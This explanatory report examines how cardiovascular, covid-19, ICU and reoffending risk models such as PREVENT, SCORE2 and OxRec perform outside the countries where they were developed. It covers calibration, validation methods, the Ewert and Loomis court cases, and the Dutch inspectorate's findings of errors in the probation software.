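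In the same press release, the senior researcher says that PREVENT "can be used globally", which is more than an average over four groupings can support. According to the release, the study was led by NYU Langone, whose researchers helped develop PREVENT. The listed funders are the US National Institutes of Health and a kidney charity, so there is no obvious commercial interest, but tests by teams unconnected to PREVENT's developers deserve extra weight. A ministry should ask for the O/E ratio in each cohort and look for the cohorts most like its own population.

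PREVENT ranked people by risk most accurately in studies of lower-risk patients, so a service that screens the general public can expect better discrimination than a clinic whose patients are all at high risk.

*The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline* points out that risk percentages from SCORE2 and PREVENT are not interchangeable, even when both models are well calibrated. A treatment threshold chosen for SCORE2 will select a different group of people if a country applies it to PREVENT.

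### Smaller studies with worse results

Maung, Trichia and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of the European SCORE2 algorithm in one European and one Latin-American cohort*, tested SCORE2 on 95,660 people in Mexico City and 1,216 in Porto. The AUC was 0.76 in Mexico and 0.72 in Portugal. They judged calibration good in Mexico, with slight overestimation at higher risk, and worse in Portugal, where the model overestimated risk more. The European model therefore appeared to do better in Mexico than in Portugal.

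Both halves of that comparison need care. The Portuguese result comes from 60 events, well below the rule of thumb, and the confidence interval for its AUC runs from 0.65 to 0.78. The Mexican result has plenty of events (2,041), but the published counts suggest more overestimation than the word "slight" implies. SCORE2 sorts people into categories by predicted risk. Under the age of 50, "high" begins at 2.5% and "very high" at 7.5%. From 50 upwards they begin at 5% and 10%. Using only the lower figures gives the smallest number of events that the model could have predicted:

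| SCORE2 category, Mexico | People | Lowest possible prediction | Fewest events predicted | Events observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40,737 | 2.5% | 1,018 | 787 |
| Very high | 14,587 | 7.5% | 1,094 | 963 |
| Both | 55,324 | | 2,112 | 1,750 |

The O/E ratio in these two categories was therefore at most 0.83, and in fact lower because many participants were over 50. Follow-up averaged 9.7 years, so people leaving the study early can explain only a little of the gap between observed and predicted events. Some of it may come from the outcome definition, which left out strokes caused by bleeding and some of the cardiovascular deaths that SCORE2 counts. The paper gives no O/E ratio or calibration slope. It reports a Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which checks for any mismatch between predicted and observed risk, and the model failed it in both cohorts. Maung and colleagues note that the result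 depends on sample size, and with 95,660 people even a trivial mismatch fails the test.

The thresholds did poorly in both places. In Portugal, the "high" and "very high" categories included 95% of the people who went on to have an event, but also 76% of those who did not.

The evidence for Japan and Hong Kong comes from a conference abstract, *Validation of the European SCORE2 algorithm in four European and non-European cohort studies* (Maung, Trichia and colleagues, 2025). It gives an AUC of 0.71 for Japan, from 430 events. For Hong Kong, with 1,306 events, the AUC was between 0.71 and 0.74, but Harrell's C, a version of the AUC that accounts for when events happen, was only 0.55. Such similar measures should not differ this much, and the abstract does not explain why they do. The gap is better treated as a question for the researchers than as proof that SCORE2 cannot rank people in Hong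 Kong. The specificity of 11% there is more telling, because it means the model flagged nearly nine in ten of the people who stayed well.

In the Netherlands, by contrast, SCORE2 predicted too few cardiovascular events. Kist, Vos and colleagues (2023), in *SCORE2 cardiovascular risk prediction models in an ethnic and socioeconomic diverse population*, linked family doctors' and hospital records to national registers for about 155,000 people in and around The Hague. The version of SCORE2 for low-risk countries, which include the Netherlands, predicted 5,495 events, but 6,966 occurred, an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 1.27. The version for moderate-risk countries had a ratio of 1.02.

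The shortfall was much larger for some groups:

| Group | O/E ratio, men | O/E ratio, women |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Highest-income fifth | 1.17 | 0.94 |
| Lowest-income fifth | 1.54 | 1.64 |
| People of Surinamese origin | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Surinamese origin, lowest income | 2.53 | 2.05 |

The AUC reflected almost none of this, at 0.70 for all men and 0.65 for Surinamese men. Using whichever version of SCORE2 fitted each group best would have raised the share of men eligible for treatment from 10% to 17%, and of women from 2% to 5%.

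These ratios are less certain than they look. Only 300 Surinamese men had events, so the rough formula above gives a range of 1.7 to 2.2 for the true ratio. Kist and colleagues report 1.89 to 1.95, which is far narrower than 300 events would normally allow. Smoking status was missing for half the people, and the analysts counted them as non-smokers. That made the predicted risk too low for any smokers among them, which raises the O/E ratio. Even so, missing data alone seems unlikely to explain the steady rise in the ratio from rich to poor.

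PREVENT's calibration also varies between groups. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* reports a calibration ratio of 0.84 for White patients in the United States and 1.18 for Asian patients, so the model erred in opposite directions for the two groups. Among Asian patients, the ratio ranged from 1.04 for those of Southeast Asian origin to 1.39 for those of Korean origin. An "Asia/other" average can hide differences this large. *Are Current Lipid Guidelines Adequate for South Asian Patients?* reports that nobody has yet run a dedicated validation of PREVENT in South Asian cohorts, and the nearest evidence is the 9,793 South Asian patients in the American data.

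One possible cause is that countries differ in what else people die of. PREVENT allows for the chance that someone dies of another cause before having a heart attack, but it puts all such deaths into a single category. According to *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations*, this makes the model understate heart risk in populations with more deaths from overdose, suicide and injury, and ordinary recalibration does not fix this. This is still a hypothesis, but a ministry can easily check how common such deaths are in its population, because most countries publish deaths by cause.

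A locally built model is not always more accurate than a foreign one. In *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, a study of a large Chinese cohort, PREVENT understated risk for men but was accurate for women. China-PAR, which Chinese researchers developed for their own population, substantially overstated risk in the highest-risk group. So did the Pooled Cohort Equations, the American model that PREVENT replaced. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* found the same problem with the Pooled Cohort Equations among Chinese and Malay people in Singapore. *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction Models in China, Japan, and Korea* links such errors to East Asians having fewer heart attacks and more strokes than Americans. It adds that many of the models these countries built in response have not been externally validated.

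### Covid-19 and intensive care

Early in the pandemic, researchers published a model to predict the risk of death for patients in hospital with covid-19. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of it in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. Its average AUC across the cohorts was 0.77, which is respectable. But its O/E ratio was 0.65, so it overstated the risk of death, and its calibration slope was 0.50, so its predictions were far too extreme.

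The test also produced 95% *prediction intervals*, which give the range in which the result at one more hospital would probably fall:

| | Average over 24 cohorts | Likely range at a new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| O/E ratio | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

A hospital adopting the model might see anywhere from a quarter of the deaths the model predicts to nearly twice as many. The whole range for the calibration slope lies below 1, so the hospital could expect, before collecting any data, to have to pull the predictions closer together. A buyer should ask for prediction intervals whenever a model has results from several places, because the confidence interval around an average shows only how precisely the average is known. It narrows as cohorts are added, even if results vary just as widely between hospitals.

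*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub et al., 2025) found 572 studies of machine-learning models that warn of a patient's decline in intensive care. Only 84 of them (14.7%) had tested the model at a hospital that supplied none of the development data. At those hospitals the AUC was 0.037 lower on average, and about half the models lost more than 0.05. The changes ranged from a gain of 0.14 to a loss of 0.39.

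Most of these tests moved a model between hospitals, not countries. Of the 84 studies, 77 used American data, and 36 used only two public American databases, MIMIC and eICU. The average loss of 0.037 therefore mostly describes moves to new American hospitals, and a European or African hospital should be prepared for a larger loss. The review also compares only AUCs. Van Calster and colleagues observe that calibration usually suffers more than discrimination when a model moves, so poor calibration is the more likely problem, and these studies did not measure it.

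### Whether a foreign validation is worth having

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever permanently validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. They would find it reassuring if a model had recently performed well in tens of varied places, with little variation between them, but they would not take this as a guarantee that it would work at the next hospital. They also question some journals' requirement that papers presenting a new model include an external validation, since developers may then report only the setting where the model did well.

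la Roi-Teeuw, van Royen and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be misled*, encourage external validation but argue that it is often neither sufficient nor required before a model goes into use, and that nobody should read it as a licence. They are responding to a common explanation for why so few models reach the clinic, which is that nobody has externally validated them. Arshi and colleagues' survey casts some doubt on that explanation, since 13 of the 17 models in clinical use had no external validation after publication.

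The two positions are closer than they sound, and Maarten van Smeden co-wrote both papers. Neither group thinks a good result elsewhere is enough to show that a model will work locally. They differ in emphasis over whether a model needs such a result at all. The case for doing without one is strongest when a hospital group builds a model from plenty of its own recent records and uses it on the same kind of patients. A test in another country would then add little, and careful internal validation directly measures how well the model works for those patients.

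The developers' internal validation of a borrowed model describes a different population, so the deployer needs a local validation whether or not foreign tests should be required. Foreign tests are also an easy way to screen models. A hospital could have learned from the published covid-19 results not to use the unadjusted model, and the Dutch results are a reason for any city with large migrant communities to check the model separately in those groups.

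A jurisdiction with thousands of recorded outcomes can reasonably consider a model that nobody has tested abroad, because it can run a better test itself. A small country that records 60 relevant events in a decade can't test a model as well, so it has to rely much more on results from similar places.

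## How reoffending tools have performed outside their home countries

Researchers have tested PREVENT and SCORE2 on millions of people in several regions, but reoffending tools have had no comparable testing. Fazel and colleagues counted more than 300 of these tools in 2016. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* notes that few have had a high-quality test outside the setting where they were developed, and that many tests report only an AUC. OxRec is the best one to study closely because its formula is public and researchers have tested the same formula in three other countries.

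### One formula in three countries

OxRec's developers built it from Swedish prison records. In all three foreign tests, researchers first applied the Swedish formula unchanged. Where the predicted risks were wrong, they replaced the baseline and multiplied everyone's weighted sum by a single number. They re-estimated the weights of individual items only if that failed.

| | Sweden | Netherlands | England | Tajikistan |
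|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released prisoners tested | 10,226 | 9,072 | 1,770 | 970 |
| What counted as violent reoffending | New conviction | New conviction | Conviction or police suspicion | New prison sentence |
| Base rate | 21% in two years | 16% in two years | 43% in two years | 15% in one year (Sweden: 12%) |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.69 (Sweden at one year: 0.74) |
| O/E ratio with the Swedish formula | – | About 0.76 | 1.73 | Well above 1 |
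| Items with no data | None | Immigrant status, severe mental disorder | Education, income, severe mental disorder | Immigrant status, neighbourhood deprivation |
| Changes to the formula | – | New baseline, one multiplier | New baseline, one multiplier | New baseline, one multiplier, new weights for time in prison |

Where a country had no data on an item, the researchers usually gave every prisoner the Swedish average. In the Netherlands, for example, they entered 30.75% for every prisoner's immigrant status. This shifts all the scores by the same amount, which a new baseline corrects, but the item no longer helps to rank prisoners by risk.

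The Dutch and English studies also used substitutes for other items. In place of a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder, the Dutch study used file notes of heavy drinking. The English study used warnings that police and custody staff had recorded about drink, drugs and mental health, and it used nationality in place of first- or second-generation immigrant status. It also counted 63% of prisoners as employed, compared with 25% in Sweden. A gap that wide is probably due partly to differences in how the two countries record work.

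The Dutch test is the closest to the original because it covers a whole country and counts convictions. The Swedish formula overpredicted violent reoffending there, and Fazel and colleagues found that the margin was close to the gap in base rates, which implies an O/E ratio of about 16/21, or 0.76. They also tested the formula on 6,329 people on probation, a group absent from the Swedish data. Only 11% of them reoffended violently within two years, so by the same reasoning the formula predicted nearly twice as much violent reoffending as occurred.

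The inputs predicted violence less strongly in the Netherlands than in Sweden, which helps explain why the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.68. The best-fitting multiplier for the predictions was 0.76 for prisoners and 0.69 for people on probation. It would have stayed close to 1 if the only difference had been that Dutch prisoners were more alike than Swedish ones. The stand-ins may be one reason the inputs predicted less well. Fazel and colleagues suggest that exact definitions could give better results and that their own figures may be a lower limit.

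Even the recalibrated Dutch formula looks doubtful at the top of the scale. It classes prisoners as high risk if their predicted risk is 30% or more. About 630 of the 9,072 prisoners scored that high, and 27% of them reoffended violently (95% confidence interval 23 to 32%), whereas accurate predictions would give a figure above 30%. The category also included only 12% of the people who went on to commit a violent crime. In a later defence of the tool, *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment*, Fazel, Sariaslan and Fanshawe (2022) concluded from the Dutch calibration plots that, if anything, the tool underestimated risk at the higher scores. That is hard to reconcile with the 27% figure, and a service that acts on the label "high risk" should ask the developers about the discrepancy.

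In England, by contrast, the Swedish formula underestimated violent reoffending, predicting about 440 cases among the 1,770 people when 765 were recorded. The researchers attributed most of the gap to their outcome, which included people whom the police suspected but no court had convicted. Official reoffending rates in the two countries are similar, which fits this explanation. The recalibrated English formula therefore predicts whether the police will at least suspect someone of violence, and a parole board that reads a 40% risk as a 40% chance of conviction will overestimate the danger. The outcomes also came only from Thames Valley Police records, which may miss crimes by people who had moved out of the area.

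Tajikistan is the most instructive case, because its base rate was close to Sweden's, yet the Swedish formula understated the risk at every level. A ministry that compared only the base rates would have expected good calibration. For *Predicting Violent Reoffending in Individuals Released From Prison in a Lower-Middle-Income Country*, clinicians interviewed prisoners shortly before release, and researchers then checked criminal records for a year. The inputs probably explain the error. In the formula, a long stay in prison lowers a person's risk, and 85% of the Tajik group had served two years or more, against 4% of the Swedes. Only 8% had an earlier conviction for violence, against 53%. The formula therefore gave low scores to people who were, on average, slightly more likely to reoffend than the Swedes.

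The size of the shortfall is unclear. The study reports an initial error of 1.76 on a measure for which it later treats zero as perfect, which suggests the figure is a shift on a logarithmic scale rather than an O/E ratio.

A new baseline and a multiplier did not fully correct the Tajik formula, so the researchers also re-estimated the weights for time in prison. They suspect that a mass amnesty in October 2019, which freed many people before the end of their sentences, had changed the relationship between time served and reoffending. If so, the new weights may be wrong for people released in a year without an amnesty.

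All three studies report good calibration after these changes, but the researchers measured it on the same people whose outcomes they had used to make the changes, which nearly guarantees an O/E ratio of 1. To find out whether a corrected formula works, researchers have to test it on people released later. Fazel and colleagues wrote in 2019 that such a test was under way in the Netherlands. The Dutch justice inspectorate's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026) found that the probation services had no consistent policy for revalidating their tools and had been running OxRec on faulty software since 2018.

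### The Level of Service scales and Static-99R

Canadian psychologists developed the Level of Service scales, which score people on their criminal history and on factors such as work, friends and drug use. In *Thirty Years of Research on the Level of Service Scales* (2014), Olver, Stockdale and Wormith pooled 128 studies of 137,931 people. Higher scores were associated with more reoffending overall, among men and women, and across broad ethnic groups. The strength of this link varied a good deal, and much of the variation was geographical. The link was strongest in Canada, weaker outside North America and weakest in the United States.

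American field studies are consistent with this. The Dutch OxRec paper cites a review of four of them that puts the AUC of the LSI-R, one of the Level of Service scales, at 0.63. Records may explain part of the difference, because Canadian researchers can look up convictions nationwide, while American studies often search one state's files and miss crimes committed elsewhere. Assessors who work near the developers may also have better training. Neither reason would help a probation service in a third country, which has to expect results more like the American ones until it has tested the tool itself. The meta-analysis also measured the link between scores and reoffending as a correlation, which reflects ranking, so it doesn't show whether a given score means the same risk in Texas as in Ontario.

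Static-99R scores men who have committed sexual offences on ten items, mostly fixed facts such as age at release and earlier convictions. Helmus, Hanson and colleagues pooled 23 samples from several countries in *Absolute Recidivism Rates Predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R* (2012). The tool ranked men by risk with reasonable consistency, but the share who reoffended at the same score differed significantly between samples. A service can therefore rely on the ranking with some confidence, but not on the published reoffending rates for each score.

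Dutch probation officers use three North American tools together: Static-99R, STABLE-2007, which scores risk factors that change slowly, and ACUTE-2007, which scores those that can change within days. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, only Static-99R has had a Dutch validation. The inspectorate found none in the probation services' files for STABLE-2007, ACUTE-2007 or the combined category that results when officers use the tools together. The Static-99R validation used data from 1995 to 2002 on prisoners and patients in secure care, whereas the probation services also assess suspects who have not been convicted. The AUC was 0.74, and nobody examined calibration.

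These scores still reach judges. The inspectorate found 65 published Dutch rulings that mention Static-99R and 30 that mention STABLE-2007. The software shows officers only a category for these tools, not a percentage. "High" begins at a 19.6% chance of reoffending on Static-99R, but at 30% for violence and 50% for any crime on OxRec. A judge who sees "high" from Static-99R and "medium" from OxRec may therefore be looking at similar risks.

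Two other Canadian instruments did worse abroad. The HCR-20 is a 20-item guide that clinicians use to judge the risk of violence, and the PCL-R is a checklist for psychopathy. Such tools tend to have an AUC of around 0.70 in small research studies. For routine use, the Dutch OxRec paper reports 0.60 for the HCR-20 in both Belgian and Scottish forensic psychiatry, and 0.55, barely better than chance, for the PCL-R among released prisoners. Fazel and colleagues add that the share of people rated high risk by the HCR-20 who were violent within a year ranged from 5% to 100% across the studies they reviewed. They developed a rival tool, so they have an interest in this comparison, but with a range that wide, the high-risk label has almost no meaning across settings.

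### What a reoffending record measures

Nearly all severe heart attacks leave a record that a hospital can use to test a heart-risk model, but a probation service can count only crimes that someone reported, the police pursued and, usually, a court punished. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people released into each of two districts commit a violent crime. If the authorities convict half of the offenders in one district and a fifth in the other, the recorded rates are 15% and 6%. A model fitted to these records will predict two and a half times the risk in the first district, although the true rates are equal. A local validation against the same records will not detect the error, however much data it uses. The service can check whether the pattern holds for outcomes that depend less on police discretion, such as convictions for serious violence.

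Legal rules also affect who is counted as reoffending. Fazel and colleagues used convictions in Sweden because Swedish courts convict people whatever their state of mental health. Many other countries acquit some defendants on grounds of insanity, so those people are not counted as reconvicted. OxRec's weight for mental disorder may therefore be too high in such a country, even if mentally ill people commit as many violent crimes there as in Sweden.

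People sent back to prison have little chance to reoffend in the community, so the base rate depends on whether the analyst counts them. Suppose 1,000 people leave prison and, within two years, 160 commit a violent crime, 240 go back to prison early for something else, and 600 do neither. The base rate of violent reoffending is 16% if the analyst counts everyone, but 21% (160 out of 760) if the analyst leaves out the 240 because nobody could observe them in the community for the full two years.

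The counting method also affects the Swedish figures. The researchers stopped following people who returned to prison, died or emigrated, and they left anyone without complete follow-up out of their two-year accuracy table. The table covers 6,716 of the 10,226 people in the test sample, and 21% of those 6,716 reoffended violently. When the researchers counted each person for as long as they could observe them, they estimated the two-year risk at 18%. Differences in counting may therefore explain part of the gap between Sweden's 21% and the Netherlands' 16%. The English study followed people until a violent offence or the end of 24 months, so someone who returned to prison for theft in the second month would count as non-violent for the remaining 22.

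Using the tool can also affect which outcomes can be observed. If a parole board keeps high scorers in prison, the people it releases will mostly have similar, low scores. The AUC will be lower among them than among all prisoners, and nobody can check whether the high scorers would have reoffended if released. The best time for a local validation is therefore before the tool influences releases.

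### Who runs the tests

Seena Fazel led the development of OxRec and is an author of all three foreign validations and a planned fourth. *External validation of a risk assessment tool (OxRec) of violent reoffending* (Dickson, Short and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth without giving results. That study will use linked national records of people released from English prisons between 2008 and 2021 and define violence by offence codes consistent with the Swedish study. This should show how much of the earlier English error came from counting police suspicions.

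Developers often take part in studies of their own tools. Across 83 studies of the nine most widely used violence tools, those with a designer of the tool among the authors reported odds ratios about twice as high as the independent studies did. This could happen without developers distorting their results, since they may train assessors more carefully than an ordinary service does or choose settings that suit the tool. The independent studies are therefore a better guide to how a tool will perform in an ordinary service.

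Some researchers also have a financial interest in the tools they evaluate. Rettinger, Rowe and colleagues (2011) disclose in *Sources of Variability in Estimates of Predictive Validity* that James Bonta and J. Stephen Wormith, both co-authors, earn royalties when services buy the Level of Service scales, as does the estate of their co-author D. A. Andrews. Wormith also co-wrote the meta-analysis that found the scales most accurate in Canada. OxRec is free and a charity funded the work, so its developers have no royalties to protect, but their reputations are still at stake.

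### Accuracy for minorities, and *Ewert v. Canada*

The legal scholar Gijs van Dijck reviewed the research behind OxRec and concluded that Dutch legal practice should stop using it for now. His reasons, according to Maastricht University's *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec*, are that the margins of error are too wide and that nobody knows whether the tool amounts to ethnic profiling.

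Fazel and colleagues replied that neighbourhood deprivation, the item people worry about most, has a very small weight. Each step up a ten-step scale multiplies the rate of violent reoffending by 1.03, whereas being male doubles it. But the steps compound (1.03⁹), so a person from the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods has a predicted rate about 30% higher than an otherwise identical person from the least deprived tenth. That is not negligible, though it is less than the effect of a drug use disorder, which multiplies the rate by 1.5.

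Fazel and colleagues also argued that minorities make up a large part of the Dutch sample, so any systematic error for them would probably show in the overall calibration plots. This argument is the weaker one, because errors for different groups can cancel out. Suppose a formula predicts 60 violent crimes among 300 people from a minority and 45 occur, while it predicts 100 among the other 700 people and 115 occur. Both totals are 160, so the overall figures don't show the error for the minority. Recalibration can hide such errors because it makes the totals match by design. The SCORE2 results from The Hague showed how much groups within one city can differ. Calculating the O/E ratio for each group would check for this directly, and Fazel and colleagues agree that it would settle the matter.

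In *Accuracy of Actuarial Procedures for Assessment of Sexual Offender Recidivism Risk May Vary Across Ethnicity*, Långström (2004) tested Static-99, the predecessor of Static-99R, on men released from Swedish prisons. The tool ranked men of Nordic and other European origin well by risk, but did not distinguish reoffenders from non-reoffenders among men of African or Asian origin. This last group was small, so the finding justifies a larger test but does not prove that the tool fails for these men.

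In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged the Canadian prison service's use of five assessment tools on him, including the PCL-R and Static-99. Their developers had worked mainly with non-Indigenous people, and the service had known for years of doubts about their accuracy for Indigenous prisoners. Canadian law requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. The government argued that this duty covered the facts in a prisoner's file but not scores calculated from them. Seven of the nine Supreme Court judges disagreed and held that the service had broken the law by continuing to use the tools without checking them.

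The judges did not find that the tools overstated the risk of Indigenous prisoners. Ewert lost his constitutional discrimination claim because he had no evidence that the tools did so. The service's failure to check whether they were accurate for Indigenous prisoners was enough to breach the statute.

The court declared that the service had breached its duty, but it banned none of the tools. It said that to keep using them, the service would have to research whether they work differently for Indigenous prisoners, and might have to change or abandon them depending on the results. Later Canadian studies found that the Static scales do predict sexual reoffending among Indigenous men, though in some samples less accurately than among white men. In 2022 Canada's Auditor General reported that the prison service was still placing Indigenous and Black men in maximum security at about twice the rate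 of other men. The Auditor General recommended that the service review its security rating scale, which was not one of the five tools in the case, with outside experts.

### *State v. Loomis* and a missing state validation

Two years before *Ewert*, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin was more lenient about a similar gap. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, which put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores in ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that the use of the scores violated his right to due process, partly because the company kept its method secret, so he could not challenge their accuracy.

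In *State v. Loomis* (2016) the court upheld the sentence. It noted that New York had tested COMPAS on its own population with satisfactory results, and that Wisconsin had not yet completed such a study. It responded to the gap with a written warning. Every pre-sentence report that contains COMPAS scores must tell the judge that:

- the method is a trade secret;
- the scores describe groups and cannot identify a particular high-risk person;
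- some studies suggest that the tool rates minority offenders as higher risk disproportionately often;
- it compares defendants with a national sample, and no study has validated it for Wisconsin;
- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

Judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence.

The warning about local validation is accurate, but a judge can do little with it. A judge who reads that a tool has no Wisconsin validation still does not know whether a "high" score there means a 30% risk or a 60% risk, or whether to adjust it up or down. The Canadian court made the agency that held the records and could run the study responsible for finding out. The Wisconsin court left the sentencing judge to deal with the uncertainty and did not order the state to complete the validation, though it said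 the warning should change as new evidence came in. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017, which left the ruling in force.

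## Checking that inputs, outcomes and software match

In the validations described so far, researchers ran the formula themselves on data they had prepared. A probation officer or nurse uses the same formula through software, after somebody has translated the questions, dropped those with no local data and typed in the weights. If any of these steps goes wrong, the service is using a different model from the one researchers tested, and the published accuracy no longer applies. A deployer can check for such mistakes before staff start using the scores, because the check needs no outcome data.

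The Dutch probation services did not check OxRec well enough. They began using it in 2018 to help them advise prosecutors and judges, and they use it about 44,000 times a year. The justice inspectorate examined the source code in 2025, and its February 2026 report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, concluded that the services had never applied the tool correctly.

### Listing the definitions

The first step is to record what each input meant in the developer's data, because the on-screen label doesn't fully define it. One OxRec input is whether a person has a job. In the Swedish data, that meant paid work for at least four hours a month. The Dutch version also counts voluntary work and caring for one's children, so a parent at home without paid work gets the weight that the developers estimated for Swedes in paid work.

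The inspectorate found that definitions differed for 11 of the 13 items in the Dutch version. This doesn't make every score wrong, because the Dutch validation also used altered definitions. Its new baseline will have corrected their effect on the average predicted risk, but not the weight given to each item.

A deployer can set out the comparison in a table like this one, which uses four of the Dutch differences. The last column gives the closest match a service could aim for.

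| | Swedish data | Dutch practice | Closer match |
|---|---|---|---|
| People scored | Prisoners on release | Prisoners, convicted people who were not in prison, and suspects | Test each group separately |
| Employment | Paid work, at least four hours a month | Voluntary work and childcare also count | Ask the Swedish question |
| Severe mental disorder, such as psychosis | Recorded for each person | No question; everyone scored as not having one | Add the question |
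| Immigrant status | Recorded for each person | No question; everyone given 30.75% of the weight | Estimate all the weights again without it |

The row on people is easy to overlook because no question on the form covers it. OxRec's one- and two-year predictions start at release, so they have no start date for a suspect awaiting trial.

The next step is to find out where staff will get each answer when they need the score, because local practice may differ even if the written definitions match. A simple check is to have two staff members separately fill in the form for the same 30 past cases. If they often disagree about an item, its definition is too loose.

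### One mismatch in an input and one in an outcome

*Against reflexive recalibration* sorts examples of badly calibrated clinical models by cause. One is PCPTRC, a prostate cancer risk model that understated risk among patients in North America and Europe. Its developers built it with data from a screening trial that had asked every man about cancer in his family, but clinic records might mention a relative's cancer only if it was aggressive, for instance if the relative died of it.

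A made-up example shows how this could make the predicted risks too low. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 men have a relative with aggressive cancer and a 40% risk themselves, 100 have a relative with mild cancer and a 30% risk, and 800 have neither and a 20% risk. In a trial that asks everyone, the first 200 men say yes and have an average risk of 35%, while the other 800 say no and have a risk of 20%. The clinic's form has the same box, but only the first 100 men count as a yes there. Their true risk is 40%, and the true risk of the other 900 is 21%, so the trial's figures are too low for both groups.

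Family history may be only part of the explanation, because clinics had also moved from taking six tissue samples per biopsy to twelve, and pathologists had begun to classify more cancers as high-grade.

A model of the seven-year risk of chronic heart and metabolic disease predicted more disease than occurred in AusDiab, an Australian population study. Its developers had defined cardiovascular disease differently from the AusDiab researchers. But their data also ran from 1989 to 2005, while the Australian data ran from 2004 to 2012, when more people were taking statins and blood-pressure drugs.

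When a model predicts more cases than local records show, the cause may be a different outcome definition or something else, such as treatment. These call for different responses, and a deployer can often separate them by recounting local outcomes under the developer's definition. Suppose a model predicts 80 cases and local records show 50. If the recount finds 70, the definition explains 20 of the 30 missing cases, and the deployer has to look for another cause for the other 10. Lowering the baseline to fit the original 50 would hide both causes.

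### Missing inputs

When the Dutch researchers had no data on an input, they gave everyone the same value. This is harmless when checking a population average, because the new baseline makes up for it. The inspectorate objects that the probation services then filled in missing inputs the same way when scoring individuals.

Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 people have a psychotic illness and a 40% risk of reoffending, and that the other 970 have a 20% risk. Then 206 of the 1,000 would be expected to reoffend. A tool that doesn't include psychosis as an input but is otherwise correct gives everyone a risk of 20.6%.

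| | People | Predicted | Observed | O/E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With psychosis | 30 | 6 | 12 | 1.94 |
| Without | 970 | 200 | 194 | 0.97 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 206 | 206 | 1.00 |

Dutch officers who knew that a person was psychotic had no way to enter this in the tool. A local validation would show perfect calibration on average, but the tool's estimates are about half the true risk for everyone with psychosis.

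Seena Fazel considers the effect minimal because no more than 3% of comparable groups have such a condition, he said in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). That is a good argument about the average score. But 3% of 43,500 assessments, the inspectorate's more exact annual figure, is about 1,300 a year, and the error always goes in the same direction for these people.

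The best solution is to collect the missing item. If the service can't or shouldn't collect it, the service should re-estimate all the weights without that item, because each weight depends on which other items are in the formula. The Dutch services had a legal reason to leave out immigrant status, since using it would have meant treating people differently by ethnicity. The inspectorate accepts that there can be good reasons to drop an item, but it criticises the failure to refit the formula afterwards, either during the Dutch validation or later with the data the services had collected since 2018.

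A service with too few outcomes to refit the model can still use an average in place of a missing input, as long as the software warns staff which facts the score leaves out. An officer assessing someone with psychosis would then know that the predicted risk is probably too low.

### The errors in the Dutch software

The inspectorate found three faults in the code and traced all of them to the launch in 2018:

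- The software used the prisoners' formula for people who had not been in prison, and the other formula for prisoners. This overstated the risk for the first group and understated it for the second.
- It classed prisoners who had served less than six months as non-prisoners.
- In the formula for general reoffending, the weight for drug use was 0.512 instead of 0.571, which understated the risk for drug users.

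The first two faults cancelled out for people with short sentences. The software wrongly classed them as non-prisoners, but it also used the prisoners' formula for non-prisoners, so their scores were correct. A tester who tried only short sentences would have seen correct results. A programmer who later fixed the swapped formulas but not the six-month rule would have started giving these people wrong scores.

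The wrong drug weight is harder to spot because its effect is small. In a formula like OxRec's, a drug user whose risk should be 50% gets about 48%. That is still enough to change the label from "high" to "medium", because the "high" category for general reoffending starts at 50%.

The inspectorate found too few software tests to catch any of this. It found no coding faults in the three tools for sexual offences. However, the manuals tell officers to combine the results when they use more than one of these tools, and the software doesn't do this for them, so officers may combine the results wrongly.

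### How much the errors mattered

To measure the damage, the inspectorate scored every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, using both the published Dutch formula and the probation software's method.

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average error where risk was understated | 4.9 points | 1 point |
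| Average error where risk was overstated | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Largest errors | More than 15 points | About 5 points |

The swap put about 21% of the combinations in the wrong category for general reoffending, but only about 6% for violent reoffending, because the two violence formulas are more alike.

These are shares of possible answers, and nobody knows the share of real people affected. Each combination of answers counts once, whether it describes thousands of defendants or none. Half of the combinations include a severe mental disorder, compared with at most 3% of real people by Fazel's figure. The "correct" scores also include immigrant status, which the services had left out on purpose, so even perfect software would have shown some error on this test. The inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026),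 says that the tool misjudged the risk in about a quarter of recommendations. That figure is higher than the report's, and the simulation can't support a claim about real cases.

Fazel said the inspectorate had overstated the problem. He and his colleagues simulated 100,000 people and found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%. If he meant violent reoffending, this matches the inspectorate's average errors, which were also about one point. If he meant general reoffending, his figure is much lower than the inspectorate's, perhaps because he simulated a more realistic mix of people or let errors in opposite directions cancel out. Even when the average difference is small, many people near a threshold could change category.

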